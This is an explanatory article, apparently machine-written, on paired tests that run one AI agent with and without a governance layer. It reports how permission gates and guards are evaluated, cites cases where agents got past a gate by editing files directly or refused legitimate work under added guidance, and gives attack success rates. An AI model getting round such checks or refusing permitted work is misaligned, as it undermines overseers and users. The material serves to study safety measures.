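# Paired counterfactual tests of AI agents: changing the execution path while the starting state, random draws and faults stay fixed

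## What a paired test of an agent is

In a paired counterfactual test of an AI agent, a tester runs the same agent twice on the same task and changes only the route by which the agent's actions reach the outside world. The tester gives both runs the same starting state, chance events and deliberately introduced errors, then attributes any difference in outcome to the route. Such a test can show what a layer of safety checks adds to an agent that also works without one.

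An agent here is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, which are functions that read or change an outside system, such as "look up this order" or "refund this charge". In a tool call, the model writes the function's name and inputs, and other software runs the function. The execution path is the route from an action the agent proposes to its effect in the outside system. Proposed actions go straight to the tools on the direct path, while on the governed path they first pass through a governance layer, which is software that checks, blocks, delays, alters or verifies them. Each condition being compared is called an arm, so the tests described here usually have a direct arm and a governed arm.

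To keep everything else the same, the tester needs a snapshot, a seed and a fault plan. A snapshot is a saved state of the environment from which both runs start. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) separates the environment's state (files, databases, balances) from the state of the running programs, and both from the history the agent sees. A seed is the number that starts a pseudorandom generator and fixes its sequence of draws, which may decide how a simulated customer words a complaint or how long a service takes to answer. A fault plan specifies the fault injection, which means deliberately causing an error, delay, loss or corruption during a run. *AgentCheck* (2026), a workbench for testing agents, sits between the agent and its tools and injects faults by changing the responses that tool calls return. A scenario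 is one task with its starting state and fault plan, and a pair is two runs of one scenario that differ only in the arm.

### One refund, run twice

An agent must refund a customer 80 dollars through a payment service. The fault plan has one entry, in which the service makes the first refund but its reply never reaches the agent.

| Step | Direct path | Governed path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent looks up the order and finds one charge of 80 dollars and no refund. | The same. |
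| 2 | The agent calls the refund tool. The call goes straight to the payment service. | The agent makes the same call. The layer records it and passes it on. |
| 3 | The service pays 80 dollars. Its reply is lost. | The same. |
| 4 | The agent receives a timeout error. | The same. |
| 5 | The agent calls the refund tool again. | The agent calls the refund tool again. The layer holds the call and reads the account back from the service. |
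| 6 | The service takes the call for a new request and pays another 80 dollars. | The layer finds the first refund, blocks the second call and returns a message that the refund exists. |
| 7 | The agent reports a refund of 80 dollars. The customer has received 160. | The agent reports a refund of 80 dollars. The customer has received 80. |

The agent's closing message is the same in both runs, but the account differs, and scoring only the messages would not reveal this.

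Lost replies do this kind of damage in tests with real agent tooling. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, injected the same fault by dropping the acknowledgement after the change had gone through. On five workflows without protection against repeats, blind retrying duplicated the action in all 400 runs. On a database workflow it produced no duplicates, because a uniqueness rule rejected the second attempt. Another common protection is an idempotency key, a label on a request that lets the service recognise a repeat and return the first result. Payment systems for agents do not always require one. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) describes a draft protocol that updates the amount spent before it returns the response. If the response is lost, a retry without a stable record of the request can count the same payment twice. The service in the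 refund example has no idempotency key.

Reading the account back does not reliably show whether a refund went through. *RetryBench* (2026) points out that a read can find nothing because the refund failed, is still pending, or went through but does not show yet. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) warns that a query can report the current count correctly while an older request is still in transit. The example assumes that the service shows refunds immediately. If they took longer to appear, the governed run could also pay twice, and the pair would then show no benefit from the layer.

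### Why one run is not enough

A tester who has only the governed run can't tell whether the layer saved 80 dollars, because that depends on what would have happened without the layer, and nobody carried out that run. Suppose the log contains a second refund request, a block and a correct final balance. The layer may have prevented the loss. But without it, the payment service might have refused the second request itself, as the database in *UndoBench* did, or the agent might have noticed the double payment and reversed it. If the agent's instructions mentioned a layer that catches duplicates, the agent may also have retried more freely than it would have without one.

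Pakhomov and Nijkamp make the same objection to a common way of explaining why agents fail, in which a person or a model reads the finished transcript and names the cause. They argue that reading the transcript cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it, so they want the alternative executed from a restored state. They study what the agent has seen earlier in its run, but the argument also applies to the sequence of actions it takes.

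Each run of an agent shows the outcome of only the path it took. In medicine, the other outcome can never be observed, because a patient who took a drug on Monday cannot also have gone without it that day. A software tester, however, can restore a snapshot of the starting state and run the agent down the other path.

Comparing average results from many runs with the layer and many without it is easier than a paired test, but it can miss the layer's effect when conditions differ between the two sets of runs. Suppose a company handles 100 refunds on the direct path, installs a layer, and handles 100 more. In the first batch, 10 replies go missing and all 10 cases end in a double payment. In the second, the network is worse and 40 replies go missing; the layer prevents a double payment in 30 of these cases and misses the other 10. Both batches are 90% correct, so the averages show no effect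 even though the layer stopped 30 double payments.

An uneven mix of tasks can distort a comparison in the same way. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested a guard for tool-using agents on a customer-service benchmark. Across models, the version that gives the agent feedback lowered task success by 7.9 percentage points in retail but raised it by 2.4 points in airline tasks and 2.5 in telecom. If one arm got more retail tasks, the measured difference would reflect the allocation of tasks as well as the effect of the guard.

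Assigning tasks to arms at random removes the systematic part of this error, because over many runs each arm gets a similar share of hard tasks and lost replies. Chance differences remain, and they are substantial in a small test. Some come from the model. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that five repetitions of the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time at temperature 0, a setting that should make a model's choices nearly repeatable. Pairing alone does not remove this variation. If the tester cannot fix the model's random draws, the two runs in a pair may differ only because the model chose differently the second time, so the tester has to repeat the pair.

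### The paired difference

A little notation keeps track of what has to stay the same. Let Y(path, s, u, f) be the outcome of a run, where s is the snapshot, u the random draws and f the injected faults. The paired difference is

D = Y(governed, s, u, f) − Y(direct, s, u, f).

If Y is 1 when the customer ends up with exactly one refund and 0 otherwise, the refund example gives D = 1 − 0 = 1. D is 0 when both runs succeed or both fail. It is −1 when the layer causes a run to fail that would otherwise have succeeded, for instance by blocking a second refund of 80 dollars that the shop owed for another item. Pairs in which one arm succeeds and the other fails are discordant. Y can also be a sum of money. If Y is dollars overpaid, the refund example gives D = 0 − 80 = −80, and a negative D means the layer reduced the overpayment.

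The difference can be attributed to the path only if s, u and f are the same in both terms. If the direct run started from another balance, its outcome would be Y(direct, s′, u, f), and the subtraction would mix the effect of the path with the effect of the balance. Influences that the notation leaves out, such as a model provider's update between the two runs, would cause the same problem. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) describes a "Counterfactual Fork", which starts from a frozen state and changes one declared factor, such as the mode of a guard. It adds that a fork alone does not prove causal identification, meaning that the design isolates the effect in question, and that a study must still declare its controls, its repeats and whatever else could explain the difference.

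Tests close to this design already exist. *From Prompts to Contracts* (2026) ran paired scenarios on one model, Claude Sonnet 4, under three kinds of enforcement: prompt instructions alone, an external filter, and a gate built into the surrounding code. It compared these two at a time and counted the discordant pairs in each direction. The nearest match to the full design is Yuvin Labs' *ConsequenceBench Public Explorer*, which describes replaying the same frozen agent, with the same model, tools, budgets, faults and retries, through a direct and a governed path. It scores this comparison separately from the agent's own ability and from whether a governance product meets its contract. Even when the agent is excellent and the governance layer fully meets its specification, the layer may add nothing. The site is a self-described development preview with only simulated effects and self-reported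 published runs, so it is so far better evidence for the design than for any result.

### Two ancestors

Paired tests descend from the matched pair in statistics, in which an experimenter compares two treatments on units that are as alike as possible. In a computer simulation, the units can be exactly alike. Herman Kahn worked on making random simulations more efficient between 1948 and 1952, according to a history in the *Proceedings of the 2017 Winter Simulation Conference*. In 1953, he and Marshall put "correlation of samples" first among the three ideas they discussed in *Methods of Reducing Sample Size in Monte Carlo Computations*. The technique is now called common random numbers. To compare two arrangements of tellers in a bank, for example, the simulator sends in the same customers at the same moments under both. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common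 random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) explains that in disease models without this technique, the difference between two simulations is the real effect plus noise, so a purely beneficial vaccine can seem to make people sicker. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) connects the technique to the matched pair by treating the seed as the unit of a classical paired comparison. Pairing makes the estimate more precise as long as the two outcomes tend to rise and fall together. Sharma uses one symbol for the seed, which fixes all the randomness in the simulator. With agents, the starting state, random draws and faults can each differ between runs independently, so each has its own letter.

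The other source of the idea is causal inference, the study of how to reason from data to causes. Researchers in this field compare a real world with an imagined one that shares the same background noise. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) credits the first diagram of this kind, the twin network, to work that Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl published in 1994. Balke and Pearl (2013), in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, explain the idea with a party. Bob does the same as Ann 90% of the time, whether she goes or stays away. Tonight both are absent, and the question is whether Bob would have come if Ann had. If he misses parties because he is sometimes ill or busy, the answer is 90%. If his only reason is that he is sometimes angry with Ann, and then does the opposite of what she does, the answer is 100%, because an angry Bob would have come tonight, so he is not angry. The attendance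 figures are identical in the two cases, so the answer depends on the hidden factor, which must have the same value in the imagined world as in the real one. Balke and Pearl write Bob's attendance as b = F(a, ε), where a is Ann's attendance and ε is everything else that affects Bob's. A twin network draws the causal diagram twice, once for each world, and connects both copies to the same ε.

In an agent test, the path corresponds to Ann, and the starting state s, random draws u and faults f together correspond to ε. Once ε is fixed, Bob must be one of four types: he never comes, he comes only if Ann does, he comes only if Ann doesn't, or he always comes. Similarly, a scenario can fail on both paths, succeed only on the governed path, succeed only on the direct path, or succeed on both. A single run rules out two of the four types, and running the other path identifies which of the remaining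 two is right, provided that s, u and f were the same in both runs and included everything else that affects the outcome. A test bench can run the second world, whereas Balke and Pearl have to calculate it from a causal model and can give only upper and lower bounds when they know only the probabilities.

The tester has to choose what the two worlds should share. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) calls this choice "a matter of imagination rather than science" and ties it to the problem at hand. For example, a layer that reads the account back may well change how often the agent retries. A tester who forces the same number of retries on both runs is therefore asking a different question from one who lets the number vary.

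### The mirror image

A related design also uses pairs and replays, but it fixes what the agent does and varies the world around it. *RetryBench* records one recovery choice and replays it in several hidden worlds, all consistent with what the agent could see. In the refund example, the choice would be "retry after the timeout". The retry completes the task if the first refund failed, but pays twice if that refund is pending or has gone through without the agent seeing it. *Same Action, Different Justification* builds matched pairs of actions with the same tool, target and parameters, where only the authorisation differs. *SSCBench* (2026) is less closely related. It keeps the agent's configuration and starting state fixed and varies the fault, which it injects only in tasks that the same configuration has already solved without one.

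These designs test whether a decision was sound given what the agent knew, or whether a check can distinguish a permitted action from a forbidden one that looks the same. In *RetryBench*, a retry that succeeds still counts as unsupported if the agent could not have known which world it was in. In a path test, the same retry would count as a success on the direct path, and a layer that blocked it would get D = −1.

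## Which causal effect the pair measures

In the refund example, the "effect of the governance layer" could mean the result of any of three calculations. A tester can replay a log of past actions through the layer and count the verdicts that change, execute one fixed list of actions on both paths and compare the results, or run the agent itself on both paths and let it react to refusals and delays. The results can differ in size and even in sign, so the tester has to choose the estimand, the exact quantity to estimate, before the study begins.

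### Three calculations on one refund

Counting changed verdicts is the easiest, because it requires only a log. Nomotic's *Counterfactual Behavioral Replay* describes a product feature that loads an agent's past actions, applies different governance settings and lists every action whose verdict would have changed. In its example, stricter thresholds change 23 of 847 verdicts, 18 towards refusal and 5 towards permission. The summary reports only the newly blocked actions, 2.1% of the total, as the "net effect".

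In the refund example, the direct run's log contains a lookup and two refund requests. The layer would allow the lookup and the first request but block the repeat, so the verdict count is 1 blocked tool call out of 3. Calculating this count issues no refunds, and the count would still be 1 if the payment service had refused the duplicate itself. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* separately records a proposed action, the decision to admit it and its effect in the world, and a verdict count doesn't include that effect.

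To measure outcomes instead of verdicts, the tester can execute the three listed calls on each path, in the same order, from the same snapshot and with the same lost reply. The customer again ends up with 160 dollars on the direct path and 80 on the governed path, so this fixed-list effect is 1 if Y records whether there was exactly one refund, or −80 if Y is dollars overpaid. No model runs during the test, so the result cannot depend on how the agent responds to a refusal.

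The total effect is the change in outcome that the path causes, including through the agent's reactions, so the agent has to run on both paths, as in the refund example. The total effect there is again 1, or −80 dollars. It matches the fixed-list effect because the agent proposed the same three calls on both paths and the refusal came only at the last one. If the agent had responded to the refusal by issuing 80 dollars of store credit through another tool, and credit counted as money in the score, the governed run would also have failed and the total effect would have been 0. The other two figures would have stayed the same.

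### Where the figures part

The table adds four more constructed cases to the example. In each, the agent owes a customer one refund of 80 dollars and succeeds if the customer receives exactly that amount. The layers differ from row to row.

| Case | Changed verdicts in the direct run's log | Fixed-list effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund example: the layer blocks the duplicate. | 1 | +1 | +1 |
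| Harmless repeats: the service recognises repeated requests. The agent retries six times and the layer blocks all six retries. | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocked lookup: the layer blocks a look at the customer's past orders. The agent concludes that it may not handle this customer and closes the case. | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Missing confirmation: the layer blocks the refund until the customer confirms. The agent asks, the customer confirms, and the agent sends the call again. | 1 | −1 | 0 |
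| Slow check: the layer blocks nothing but holds each refund for a minute. The agent takes the wait for a failure and sends a second refund. | 0 | 0 | −1 |

If repeats are harmless, a monthly report could list six prevented duplicates even though the customer would have received 80 dollars either way. The blocked lookup doesn't directly affect the money, but the customer loses the refund because the agent gives up. The missing confirmation produces the opposite error. The direct run's list contains no question to the customer, so the fixed-list test attributes to the layer a failure that the real agent avoids.

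The fixed-list effect also depends on which run supplied the list. In the confirmation case, the governed run's list contains two refund requests with a question to the customer between them. On the direct path, both requests go through and the customer receives 160 dollars, while the layer passes only the confirmed request. The effect is then +1 instead of −1, even though the layer, agent and task are the same.

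To relate the figures, let A_d be the list of actions the agent proposes on the direct path and A_g the list it proposes on the governed path. Let Y(path, list) be the outcome of sending a list down a path, with s, u and f fixed.

Fixed-list effect = Y(governed, A_d) − Y(direct, A_d)

Reaction effect = Y(governed, A_g) − Y(governed, A_d)

Total effect = Y(governed, A_g) − Y(direct, A_d)

The total effect is the sum of the fixed-list effect and the reaction effect. It is 0 + (−1) = −1 for the blocked lookup and −1 + 1 = 0 for the missing confirmation.

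Tests with real models show similar gaps. *LEANGUARD* replayed the runs of unguarded customer-service agents through its rules. The rules would have denied 312 invalid calls and 187 out-of-order calls, among others, but only 33 of all these calls had executed and changed anything. The true number could be higher because the replay could not check whether customers had consented. Even so, counting refusals would greatly overstate how many changes the guard could have prevented.

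Another weakness of counts from a governed run is that they rise when the agent repeats itself. *MENTOR* (2026), a study of software shields for agents, shows a flight-search run in which the shield refused all 50 calls, including read-only ones, while the agent mostly cycled through the same three. In *LEANGUARD*, one small model under a fixed policy ran into 271 blocks on 141 distinct actions when the refusal gave no reason, and 144 blocks on 104 actions when it gave one. Actions were rarely completed after a block as in the confirmation case. Across five models, agents later met the missing requirement and executed 34 of 620 denied actions when given no reason, and 48 of 526 when given one.

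The reaction effect can also be the entire effect. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) gave agents a harmless task, checking a server's free disk space. In one condition, the server displayed a notice denying access to agents, although the login and commands still worked. Every agent finished the task without the notice, and every agent stopped when shown the notice with no further instructions. A fixed list of commands would have run equally well in both conditions. The researchers hoped the agents would stop, so the drop in completed tasks counts in the notice's favour, but an operator would still have to know about the drop.

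*AgentGuard* (2026) likewise leaves the tools unchanged and adds written guidance to a coding agent's input, so its fixed-list effect is zero by design. In 300 runs per condition, each with one planted trap, full success rose from 21.7% without the guidance to 35.0% with it. The guided agent also refused or dropped legitimate work in 19.3% of runs, which the unguided agent never did. The gain outweighed the loss on these tasks, but the reverse could be true on tasks without traps.

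An agent's design determines how much it can react to a refusal. In an ordinary agent loop, the reason for the refusal enters the model's context, and the model can rephrase the command or try another tool. *KAIJU* (2026) describes a design in which the model writes its whole plan before the gate examines any of it, and a blocked step returns only a generic error. In that design, the fixed-list effect should be closer to the total effect. Researchers working on self-driving cars call the two kinds of test open-loop and closed-loop. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that an open-loop test compares planned routes with recorded ones, while a closed-loop test puts the planner in the situations its own driving produces.

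### Where the runs branch

The fixed-list effect is a controlled direct effect, which is the change in outcome when a tester alters one factor (here, the path) and holds an intermediate factor fixed (here, the list of proposed actions). A tester could instead fix the number of retries or replace the layer's refusal message with an ordinary timeout, and each choice would define a different controlled direct effect. An engineer can use the fixed list to check whether the duplicate check works. A shop deciding whether to install the layer needs the total effect, because its agents will react to the layer.

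To measure the total effect on a whole task, the tester must let the agent react and also branch the runs early enough. Suppose that 1 refund task in 100 loses a reply and that the layer prevents a double payment each time. If the tester branches every pair just after a lost reply, D is 1 in every pair. If the pairs branch at the start of the task, D is 1 in only one pair out of 100, and the average is 0.01. Now suppose the layer also blocks an early lookup in 2 other tasks out of 100, after which the agent gives up. The average from the start becomes (1 − 2)/100 = −0.01, but the average from the late branches is still 1, because the blocked lookups happen before those branches begin.

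Both results are correct for their own estimand. A late branch measures the effect of having the layer from the branch point on, among runs that reach that point. *OptionWorld* (2026) used late branches to test ways of helping AI personal assistants. It resumed stalled tasks from saved checkpoints, ran three continuations per condition up to day 60 of the simulation, and compared forms of support such as supplying a missing fact. The results apply to rescuing stalled tasks and do not show what the same support would do if every assistant had it from the first day.

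Pakhomov and Nijkamp make the same distinction for tests that alter only the history an agent sees at a frozen state. Such a test measures the controlled direct effect of what the agent sees, with the world left as it is. If the event being studied also changed the world, measuring the total effect requires branching before the event or adding an arm that changes the history and the world together. In the refund example, a tester might branch after the double payment and show the agent the layer's refusal message. The agent would then read that the layer had stopped a payment the customer had already received, which never happens with a working layer.

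An early and a late branch give the same pair when the two runs are identical until the layer first intervenes. *LEANGUARD* came close to this on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. Both runs started from the same saved state and the model always chose its most probable next word, so the transcripts should have matched up to the first call that the guard stopped. They matched up to that point in 82.8% of pairs.

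### Four premises

Even with the right branching point, the difference between two runs is the total effect for that scenario only if four premises hold.

**The path must be the only difference between the two runs.** Otherwise, D also includes the effect of whatever else changed. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) compares 101 runs from before a governance layer went live with 246 from after, and names shifting tasks, an adapting user and unrelated improvements as possible confounders. It also divides the later runs into 193 in which a rule fired and 53 in which none did. That split cannot isolate the layer's effect either, because whether a rule fires depends on what the agent was already doing.

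Letting users choose the path causes a similar problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier approves or blocks risky actions in place of the user. Among sessions that a safety pipeline had flagged, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These were different sessions in real use, and people may have kept manual approval for their riskier work. Even on a test bench, if a layer is added together with a new prompt or a longer time limit, the layer is no longer the only difference between the paths. More runs do not fix any of these problems, because the unwanted difference is present in every run.

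**Each run is unaffected by other runs.** Suppose both runs of the refund pair use the same account. If the direct run goes first, it leaves 160 dollars with the customer. The governed run then blocks its own refund request but inherits the wrong balance, so both runs fail and D is 0. If the governed run goes first, the agent in the direct run finds the refund already there and stops. Both runs succeed and D is again 0, so either order hides an effect of 1. *AgentGuard* avoided this by starting every run in a fresh container with the same copy of the code, which isn't possible in a live system shared by many customers.

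**The path is a well-defined treatment.** "The governed path" has to mean one particular layer, with its rules, permissions and refusal messages. On DTap, *LEANGUARD* ran with permission to read records but not change them. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where harmless tasks rarely need to change a record, success on those tasks hardly changed (75.1% and 75.3%), while attack success fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The large drop in harmless-task success elsewhere therefore came mostly from the lack of write permission. The same software with write permission would be a different treatment with a different effect.

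The text of a refusal may also matter. On the customer-service benchmark, task success was 72.7% without the guard, 68.9% when the guard refused without giving reasons, and 70.9% when it gave reasons. Only the drop to 68.9% was statistically significant, and the two guarded versions did not differ significantly. If a tester pools results from different versions of a layer, or the vendor updates the layer during the test, the average covers a mixture of versions that nobody will deploy.

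**Background noise is shared.** Suppose a layer passes everything and an agent retries at random after half of all timeouts. If each run makes its own random choice, the results differ in half of the pairs, with the governed run doing better in a quarter of all pairs and worse in another quarter. With shared draws, D is 0 in every pair, which is correct because the layer has no effect. In *LEANGUARD*, the largest model's two guarded versions had different outcomes on 73 tasks. On 51 of those, neither run received a refusal, so the guard's replies cannot explain the difference.

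If only this premise fails, the average over many pairs can still be right, as long as the noise is unrelated to the arm. But a single discordant pair no longer shows that the path caused the difference in that scenario.

### Capability, conformance and added effect

The total effect depends on the agent, layer and task together, so the layer may contribute little to a good score on the governed path. For this reason, ConsequenceBench, from Yuvin Labs, scores the frozen agent's runs on the two paths separately from capability and conformance. The capability scorecard covers an agent that investigates and acts in simulated worlds owned by the evaluator. The conformance scorecard covers a named build of a governance product. The evaluator tests that build against the product's declared contracts for evidence, authorisation, execution, reading back results, meeting obligations and compensating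 for errors.

The scores must be kept separate, as an invented example shows. Suppose a layer meets its contracts in every test. A careful agent leaves 95 of 100 worlds correct without the layer and 96 with it, while a careless agent goes from 60 to 85. Conformance is perfect in both cases, but the layer adds 1 point for the careful agent and 25 for the careless one, and the careful agent would still rank first by governed score.

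Conformance can also be mistaken for an effect when the layer guarantees the outcome being measured. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026) presents a "governed vs. ungoverned counterfactual" for agents that run machine-learning experiments. Without governance, 43 of 50 trials left no entry in the record, and all 43 had failed. With governance, the record was complete because the system's structure forces it to be. The comparison is useful for measuring how much the ungoverned path leaves unrecorded, but it doesn't show whether governance led to better experiments.

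Yuvin Labs' account of the frozen comparison doesn't make clear whether only the agent is frozen, so that it can still react to a refusal, or its sequence of actions is frozen too. The site lists retries among the things that stay the same on both paths. The comparison gives a total effect if this means the same limit on retries, and a controlled direct effect if it means the same retries.

The public catalogue lists 100 scenarios, 300 worlds, five domains and 70 opportunities for unsafe action. Yuvin Labs says its self-reported development runs on these simulated worlds are not official safety rankings, and the runs do not yet support any estimate of how much a governance layer adds.

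### Detection accuracy and outcome effect

Developers often describe a governance layer by its false positive rate, the share of harmless actions it blocks, and its false negative rate, the share of dangerous actions it lets through. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the auto mode classifier has a false positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls and a false negative rate of 17% on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. These rates describe the classifier's verdicts, and converting them into an effect on outcomes requires at least two further facts about the agent.

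The harm a classifier prevents depends partly on how often the agent attempts something dangerous. If the agent makes 100 dangerous attempts in 1,000 tasks, a classifier that misses 17% of them stops 83. If it makes only one, the classifier stops fewer than one on average. These numbers are upper limits on the harm prevented, since some attempts would have failed anyway and the agent may reach the same result by another route.

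The other is what the agent does after a block. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 200 tool calls has about a 55% chance of at least one wrong block, if the errors are independent (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰). Anthropic reports that after a wrong block the agent retries once and usually finds another way. But after three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the agent halts and control passes to the user, or the process ends if the program is running unattended. A wrong block can therefore delay the task by a few seconds or stop it entirely.

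Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) measured both verdicts and outcomes in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling "my stale job" where several jobs looked alike, and ran the same model with and without auto mode. The gate let through 115 of 142 dangerous actions (81.0%) and blocked 22 of 111 safe ones (19.8%). It missed some dangerous actions because it did not examine file edits inside the project. When the expected command was missing, agents often edited the underlying file directly, which had the same effect. Agents completed 29.7% of tasks safely without the gate and 32.8% with it, a net gain of four tasks out of 128.

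The results by type of task show that verdicts and outcomes can be only loosely connected. For job cancellations, the gate made 15 correct blocks and 6 wrong ones, and safe success stayed at 28.1%. For service restarts, it made one correct block and 13 wrong ones, yet safe success rose from 43.8% to 59.4%. Ji and colleagues credit that gain to blocked restarts in production, but one correct block can hardly account for five more successes among 32 tasks. Agents may have changed course after wrong blocks, or the two sets of runs may have differed by chance.

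Anthropic's announcement of August 2026 reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers rejected 143 of these commands, and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Nobody executed any of the commands, so the study compares only verdicts. The announcement also includes an outcome test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which planted hostile instructions in 72 scenarios and ran each scenario ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but the average success rate without the gate was only 0.09%, so the gate could lower the success rate of these attacks by at most 0.09 percentage points.

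OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was tested on the same scenarios in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% with automatic review, a difference of 13.2 percentage points. Codex's review let more attacks through than auto mode did, but its measured effect was larger because the agent it protected was easier to attack. The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, so neither difference is a fixed property of the gate.

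A guard can also help on one set of tasks and hurt on another. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that its guard reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of hijacked agents, from 25.1% to 1.2% and raised the score for useful work from 89.7 to 90.7. On AgentHarm, which tests agents with malicious requests, the same guard cut the malicious score from 22.8 to 3.4 but also lowered task completion from 70.9 to 52.8. A competing guard, TS-Guard, classified only 56% of 100 human-checked recordings correctly, yet in the AgentDojo runs it cut successful attacks to 6.2% and raised the score for useful work to 92.8. These results do not contradict each other, because the recordings came from a different source, but a buyer who saw only the 56% would have expected little from TS-Guard.

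## Changing the path and nothing else

A governance layer usually does more than run checks, so it is hard to make the path the only difference between the arms. Suppose the shop in the refund example buys a layer that blocks duplicate payments. The layer may also add a paragraph to the agent's instructions, replace the refund tool with one that requires an order number, retry failed calls, repair badly formatted ones, add half a second to every call and return its own error messages. If the governed agent does better, any of these changes could be the reason.

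*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) is an example of such a bundle. On 26 tasks, an agent's success rate rose from 46.2% with no policies to 71.8% with two and 78.2% with five. One policy made the agent decline questions outside its scope. Another added warnings to the descriptions of tools that often return errors, and a third gave the agent a playbook for choosing among tools. A team could add the warnings and the playbook to its existing agent without buying a layer, so the 32-point gain doesn't show how much checking the agent's actions contributes.

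Instructions also work differently from checks. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that prompt text changes how likely an agent is to propose an action but cannot stop one that it does propose. A layer with its own prompt text therefore changes which actions the agent proposes before the layer has refused any.

Removing a layer can change other parts of the system, just as adding one can. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes an assistant for the control room of an electricity grid and compares it with a version without governance. The ungoverned version keeps the model and the underlying tools, but receives raw tool outputs of up to 12,000 characters and a prompt telling it to answer directly. The comparison measures what governance contributes only if "governance" includes the governed version's prepared tool outputs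 and different prompt.

### What has to match

The tester has to decide before the first run which features belong to the layer. The table gives a default for each.

| Feature | Default | When a difference belongs to the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Same in both arms | The layer itself sends some requests to another model |
| Instructions to the agent | Same | The layer ships with its own instructions |
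| Tool names, descriptions and output formats | Same | The layer replaces the tools |
| Limits on steps, tokens, time and memory | Same ceiling, including whatever the layer uses | The layer exists to impose a limit |
| Retries within a run | Same rule for the agent | The layer retries calls itself |
| Repeats of broken runs | Same rule, fixed in advance | Never |
| Parser that reads the agent's calls | Same | The layer repairs calls |
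| Parser that scores the result | Same | Never |
| Run order and server load | Balanced between arms | Never, although a delay that the layer adds does belong to it |

Even the model version can be wrong, because a provider's label does not always identify the model that answers. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran six models on safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds (programs that organise a model's calls into a longer process). Gringras had to discard 2,000 records labelled as Gemini 3 Pro because Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced them. Another 66 records contained the prompt for a different question.

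One scaffold also changed the questions by splitting each into parts for separate model calls, most of which no longer included the multiple-choice options. Measured safety fell by 7.3 percentage points. But switching the same questions from multiple choice to open answers, which also required a different scoring method, changed scores by about 5 to 20 points on most benchmarks. Some of the drop may therefore come from the altered questions rather than less safe behaviour. Gringras attributes the effect to the whole scaffold as implemented, including its internal prompts. In a separate check, a faulty text-matching rule in the scoring code produced a false gap of 48 points.

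In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) planned to give three scaffolds the same tools on a benchmark of general-assistant tasks. But one scaffold kept its default web browser while the other two had web search and a text editor, so any comparison with the first scaffold mixes the effect of the scaffold with the effect of its tools. A software defect on the provider's side also broke more runs with the two web-search scaffolds than with the browser scaffold. When Starace excluded the affected runs instead of counting them as failures, the gap between the best and worst scaffold for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks grew from 14 points to 28. However, excluding runs can also give the scaffolds different mixes of tasks.

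Memory and time limits also affect results. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested one Claude model on the same coding tasks under six resource settings. From the strictest setting to no limit at all, success rose by 6 points and the share of runs lost to infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%. Up to about three times the specified resources, the increase mostly prevented crashes in runs that would have failed anyway. Beyond that, agents could install large packages and run heavy tests, which let them solve tasks they couldn't solve before. A layer that runs in the agent's own container and uses its memory could therefore lower success even if it blocks no actions. One solution is to set limits so generous that they no longer affect the score, as Terminal-Bench did for version 4.0 of its coding benchmark, using Anthropic's method.

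Two arms with the same resource limits can still use very different amounts of time and tokens. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that the choice of surrounding software changed the number of tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40, while success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that operate graphical interfaces. Removing the caps on recovery attempts raised successes from 185 to 188 out of 225, but the runs took 3.7 times as long and used 2.4 times as many tokens. If only one arm has such caps, the comparison partly measures how much time and how many tokens each arm could use. The tester should therefore report time and token use alongside success rates. Timing can also affect which faults a run encounters, since a slower run may miss a fault scheduled for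 a particular moment.

Testers can bias a comparison by repeating failed runs until one arm looks better, a problem listed in *Fugue*, a tool that fixes the inputs of agent experiments before they start. They can guard against this by writing a rule in advance for when to replace a result. Agarwal and Jain (2026) used such a rule in *FIRE*, where they tested rules for intervening at moments that had preceded a coding agent's past failures. They kept every result from a fair attempt. When an attempt wasn't fair, they used the first fair result from the recovery sessions.

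Agarwal and Jain randomised the order of five conditions, but the provider's rate limits broke many runs in the second of two rounds. In that round, the condition without rules kept 25 of its 30 original results, while all 30 results for another condition came from the second recovery session. If the service was slower or faster that day, the difference mostly affected one of these conditions. Anthropic has noticed that success rates vary with the time of day, probably because of traffic, but has not measured the effect. It is safest to run both arms of a pair close together, choose at random which goes first, and spread the pairs over several days.

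### Two rules in a hotel market

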